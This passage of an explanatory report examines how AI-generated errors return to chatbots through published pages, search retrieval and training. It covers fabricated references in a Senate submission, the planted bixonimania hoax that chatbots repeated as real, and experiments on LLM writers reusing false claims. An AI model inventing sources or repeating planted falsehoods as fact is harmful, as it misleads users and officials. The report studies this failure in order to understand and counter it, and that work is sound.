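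It may also be wrong to treat the group as having a single intent. The vice-president said he hadn't written the submission. If so, he may have trusted the author, who in turn trusted the AI, and neither need have meant to mislead anyone. An organisation is still responsible for a submission it lets out under its name, which is easier to establish than whether anyone meant to mislead.

The journalist Chris Uhlmann, who appeared alongside the group, complained that Senator Ananda-Rajah was accusing it of disinformation "for making an error". The Australian Senate's *Chapter 1* (2026) notes that most definitions reserve "disinformation" for deliberate deception and use "misinformation" for falsehoods that people spread unintentionally. Ananda-Rajah's phrase "falsifying evidence" implies deliberate deception, but nothing in the published exchange proves it. Her other description, "sloppy", is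 much easier to defend, since a few searches would probably have revealed the problem.

People in the inquiry also made mistakes, with no sign of bad faith. Ananda-Rajah described seven out of 15 as more than half, when it is 47%. Canavan quoted a line about the wisdom of knowing nothing as if it came from Plato's *Apology*, when it is a popular paraphrase. Nobody would call either mistake disinformation. Citing seven nonexistent sources in one document is a far worse failure, but calling an error dishonest requires separate evidence in each case.

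The committee decided that the boundary between misinformation and disinformation was neither easy to determine nor important. That is right for officials reading a submission, because a nonexistent report misleads them whatever the submitter intended. But intent matters for the penalties the committee suggested for fraudulent work, since fraud normally requires an intention to deceive.

The best evidence of intent would be the drafts and the conversation with the chatbot. Someone who asked it to find studies of contamination near wind farms probably expected real ones. It would be harder to claim that expectation after asking it to add 15 references to a finished text and sending the result to a government without opening any of them.

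## How AI errors return to the sources that chatbots use

When a parliamentary committee puts a submission online, search engines can index it and chatbots that search the web can find it. If the submission contains a claim that another chatbot invented, the claim may turn up in a later answer, this time with a link to a real page. This loop has four steps:

1. A model produces an error.
2. Someone publishes it, for example in a blog post, a report or a journal article.
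3. A search index or a collection of training text takes in the page.
4. A later answer repeats the error and presents the page as its source.

A reader who looks up a study that a chatbot invented usually finds nothing. But if a real document repeats the error and a chatbot then cites that document, a reader who follows the link will find the same claim there. At the Technion, people who clicked on a chatbot's sources mainly checked whether its summary matched them, and an error of this kind would pass that check.

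### Retrieval and training

The quicker way for an error to return is through retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. The software turns the user's question into a search, ranks the results and copies passages from the best matches into the text that the model receives. The model then uses these passages to write an answer, usually with links. It may have learned something that contradicts a false passage, but on an obscure subject it probably hasn't. A false page can therefore affect answers as soon as a search engine indexes it.

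Training is slower than retrieval, because collecting web pages, filtering them and building a new model can take months. A claim that appears on only one or two pages may have little effect on the model. A chatbot that relies on retrieval can stop repeating an error once the page drops out of the index, but deleting the page doesn't remove the error from a model that has already learned it.

Outside climate, there is good evidence that invented material gets published. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of open-access biomedical papers that flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references. These references paired plausible titles and authors with identifiers that led to unrelated papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The audit could not establish which models, if any,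 had produced the fabrications.

Whether an error multiplies or dies out depends on how many new pages each false page leads to:

**new false pages per existing one = answers that draw on the page × share that repeat the error × share of those that someone publishes**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 chatbot answers draw on a false page, half of them repeat the error, and people publish one in every 1,000 of the false answers. The page would lead to 0.5 new pages on average, those would lead to another 0.25, and so on, for a total of two pages including the original. If people published three in every 1,000, each page would lead to 1.5 others, and the number of pages would keep growing. The example probably overstates the spread, because it assumes that chatbots use every new page as often as the first, whereas pages on the same subject compete for the same searches.

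### Bixonimania, an invented illness

The best-known case of chatbots picking up a planted falsehood is medical. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it. Preprints are studies posted online before other scientists have reviewed them. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in the journal *Nature*, gives examples of how chatbots responded.

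| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| April 2024 | First fake preprint; Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe the condition as real |
| 6 May 2024 | Second fake preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes a paper that cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
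| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Within weeks of the first blog post, Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted it. Osmanovic Thunström had planned the experiment around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training text. But a few weeks is very little time to train and release a new model, so web search probably explains the earliest answers better.

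The team had made the hoax easy to detect. In the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the participants are "made-up individuals", and one of the funders is the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. Other clues required some scientific knowledge to spot. *Bixonimania* defines blue light as having wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and refers to skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

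Nobody else had written about bixonimania, so at first a search for the name could find only the team's own pages. The chatbots did better with questions about symptoms alone, which many genuine pages covered. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after ruling these out.

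The same difference should apply to climate questions. A chatbot that searches for the cause of global warming will find thousands of accurate pages, and one false page is unlikely to outweigh them. But if someone asks about contamination at a wind farm that doesn't exist, the only page that names it may be the one where it was made up. Errors about named projects, studies and local effects are therefore more likely to return than errors about basic climate science.

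The journal paper was a study of 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, found that patients with more severe cases tended to have more screen time. When discussing the possible effects of screens, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. They had presumably not read the preprint closely. It is not known how they found it or whether a chatbot was involved.

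Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made LLMs more likely to treat the illness as real. This is plausible, since a search engine may well rank a journal above a blog. To confirm it, someone would have to compare chatbots' answers from before and after November 2024.

Bixonimania is good evidence that chatbots can repeat claims from a false page and that scientists can cite the page as fact. But a person invented the illness on purpose, so the case is not a complete loop that begins with an AI error. The main false documents remained available for almost two years and disappeared only after an article in *Nature*. Several chatbots began to describe bixonimania as fake after that article, presumably because their searches now found reports of the hoax.

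### Returning a model's articles to it

*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) tested whether errors last longer when models read their own earlier work, which bixonimania doesn't show. The study, done at the University of Science and Technology of China, used small simulated communities of LLM writers. Liu took 12 facts, none about climate science, and made a false version of each by changing one detail. One false version moved a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars from Washington to Houston, and another changed the year the musician Carlos Santana was born.

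Each of four models (versions of Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM) ran its own community for every fact. In each of five rounds, two writers read 12 short items and used them to write an article of about 200 words for a general audience. Six of the items gave the false version, two gave the correct one, and two provided context.

Liu varied only the remaining two items. From the third round on, one branch of the community received the two articles its own writers had produced in the previous round. The other branch received outside material, three-quarters of which gave the false version. Liu kept the other ten items, the order, the space allowed for each item and the model settings the same in both branches.

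An LLM then judged whether each article contained the complete false claim and whether it endorsed or rejected the claim. Liu's main measure of persistence was the number of articles that contained the claim without rejecting it. This count included articles that only reported that some people placed the briefing in Houston. The table gives the results for the final round, with 96 articles in each branch.

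| Articles that | Outside material | Own articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Rejected it | 15 | 18 |
| Adopted the correct version | 25 | 22 |

Returning the articles raised the share that contained the false claim by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 13.5). The other differences could be due to chance, including the one on Liu's main measure. Endorsement fell by 8.3 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 22.9 to a rise of 6.3.

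Kimi accounted for six of the seven extra articles that contained the false claim. The claim appeared in 23 of its 24 articles when its own work came back as a source and in 17 of 24 when it did not. When a second LLM judged the same articles, Kimi's increase was seven, and the combined count for the other three models fell by two. Those models had little room to get worse, however, because nearly all of their articles contained the false claim in both branches.

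Liu highlights the combination of more false claims and less endorsement of them. A writer who reads conflicting accounts may report both and take no side. The article then sounds careful, but the next writer will still see the word "Houston" in it. A climate article could similarly report that some sources put sea level rise since 1901 at two metres. A fact-checker who looked only for false claims that the article endorses might pass it, and a reader could still remember the figure.

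The return of generated text mattered much less than the supply of false text from outside. Even when no generated text was returned, 89% of the final articles contained the false claim, which is unsurprising because false items outnumbered correct ones three to one. That ratio is far worse than for well-known climate facts, though perhaps not for an obscure claim about a single project. Because the outside supply continued until the end, the experiment can't show whether returned articles could sustain an error by themselves. Stopping that supply after the second round would have tested this.

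### Removing the false detail

Liu also tried to break the loop by editing earlier articles. The edits made the false detail vague without adding a correction, such as a sentence explaining that the briefing was in Washington. For example, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". The word count and the rest of the text stayed the same. Two of the models then wrote new articles from either the original or the edited versions.

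The edits made almost no difference. Over two runs with the 12 facts, 71 of 96 articles based on the originals included the false claim without rejecting it, compared with 72 of 96 based on the edited versions. The second LLM judge counted 72 and 69. One new article again reported that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston, because the outside items still placed it there.

The test may understate the effect of editing. Liu edited only the articles that reported the false claim without taking a side, which were 28 of 60, counting those for three extra facts used to develop the method. The unedited articles stayed in the comparison and diluted any effect. For one of the extra facts, a false quotation, editing removed the error from all of GLM's new articles in both runs, but each run had only two articles.

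The results suggest that cleaning up a single page does little while other pages repeat the same error. An explicit rebuttal might work better, as it did for human readers in Spearing and colleagues' experiment, but Liu didn't test one.

Copies are also hard to recognise. If three websites rewrite the same chatbot answer, a later chatbot may treat the three pages as independent support. Liu suggests that retrieval systems should record which pages derive from which, so that rewrites of one account don't count as separate evidence. Liu also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers kept adding generated answers to a collection of searchable documents. These answers could push human-written material down the search rankings, which would leave a chatbot with fewer independent pages to compare.

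### What changes when models retell a text

Liu supplied the errors, but a model can also damage accurate text by retelling it. In *Lost Before Translation*, Gemini 3.0 Flash retold a 195-word news article about library renovations 100 times in a row, and each new copy of the model saw only the previous version. The researchers tracked 26 facts and other details from the original, and an average of 8.8 survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings, and the text shrank to about 50 words.

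The name of the city always remained, but most percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt soon disappeared. Half of the expressions of doubt were gone after one retelling. This early loss matters more for ordinary use than the result after 100 retellings, because a real text may pass through only two or three models before a person reads it.

In a second test, the researchers used ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very cautious to extremely confident. After 100 retellings, all ten had moved close to the same moderate level of confidence, about 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. If climate text behaves the same way, repeated retelling would misstate how certain findings are, even if every figure stayed the same. A finding in which the IPCC has low confidence would sound firmer, and the well-established finding that human activity has warmed the planet would sound less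 certain.

People who read the final versions rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts correctly.

The researchers instructed the models to pass on "the important parts" of the information, which explains part of the loss. A model that left out a percentage was doing roughly what they had asked. The models mostly deleted details rather than replacing them with false ones, so the experiment is better evidence that retelling removes context than that it creates falsehoods.

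*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, and the articles lost accuracy. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and current ones may preserve facts better.

### Why simulated chains say little about people

Some researchers use chains of models to study how rumours spread among humans. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) is an audit of 576 simulations that use models to study social behaviour, on many subjects. PIMMUR is an acronym for six standards that a simulation should meet. For instance, the instructions should not steer the models towards a particular result, and the models should not be able to guess what the experiment is about. About 91% of the simulations failed at least one standard.

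The auditors reran a version of the telephone game, in which each of 15 simulated people passes a message to the next. The original researchers had told the models to pass it on "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the message drifted from the original significantly faster. The high fidelity in the original experiment was therefore at least partly due to the instruction, and does not show that people pass on rumours accurately.

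The auditors also report no statistically significant difference between models that received no instruction about accuracy and models told to be as inaccurate as possible. But the difference narrowly missed significance, so this is weak evidence that the two groups behaved alike. Their measure compares the overall meaning of two texts, which makes it a poor test of accuracy. "Sea level rose by 20 centimetres" and "sea level rose by 200 centimetres" would probably score as very similar.

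This criticism is weaker for experiments about the models themselves. When one LLM summarises a page that another wrote, it isn't standing in for a person, so a chain of models is a fair way to study what happens. The wording of the instruction still matters. Liu told the writers to use the supplied material, which may have encouraged them to mention the false version, and gave them no way to check it. A chatbot told to compare its sources and leave out unsupported claims might behave quite differently.

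Neither kind of experiment can replace a study of what people repeat to each other, because a model passes on a message as instructed, while a person may forget a chatbot's answer, find it too dull to mention or think it sounds wrong.

### Whether a climate error has gone all the way round

None of these studies documents a complete loop for a climate claim. In the closest case, the Senate committee published the Australian campaign group's submission, which named a nonexistent wind farm. To complete the loop, a chatbot would have to find the submission and repeat the claim as fact. This could easily have happened without anyone noticing, since most conversations with chatbots are private.

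Finding the same error in a later answer would not prove this, because chatbots learn from similar text and two of them could invent the same plausible report independently. A link to the submission in the later answer would be much better evidence. So would a test in which the chatbot repeats the claim when its search results include the submission and stops when researchers remove it. Researchers would also need the group's drafts or its chatbot conversation to confirm that the original error came from an AI.

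The wind farms in the Australian submissions would no longer make a good test, because journalists have since reported that they don't exist. A chatbot that searches for them may now find the correction along with the error. A more promising test would use an invented reference that nobody has exposed yet, in a document that few people have read.
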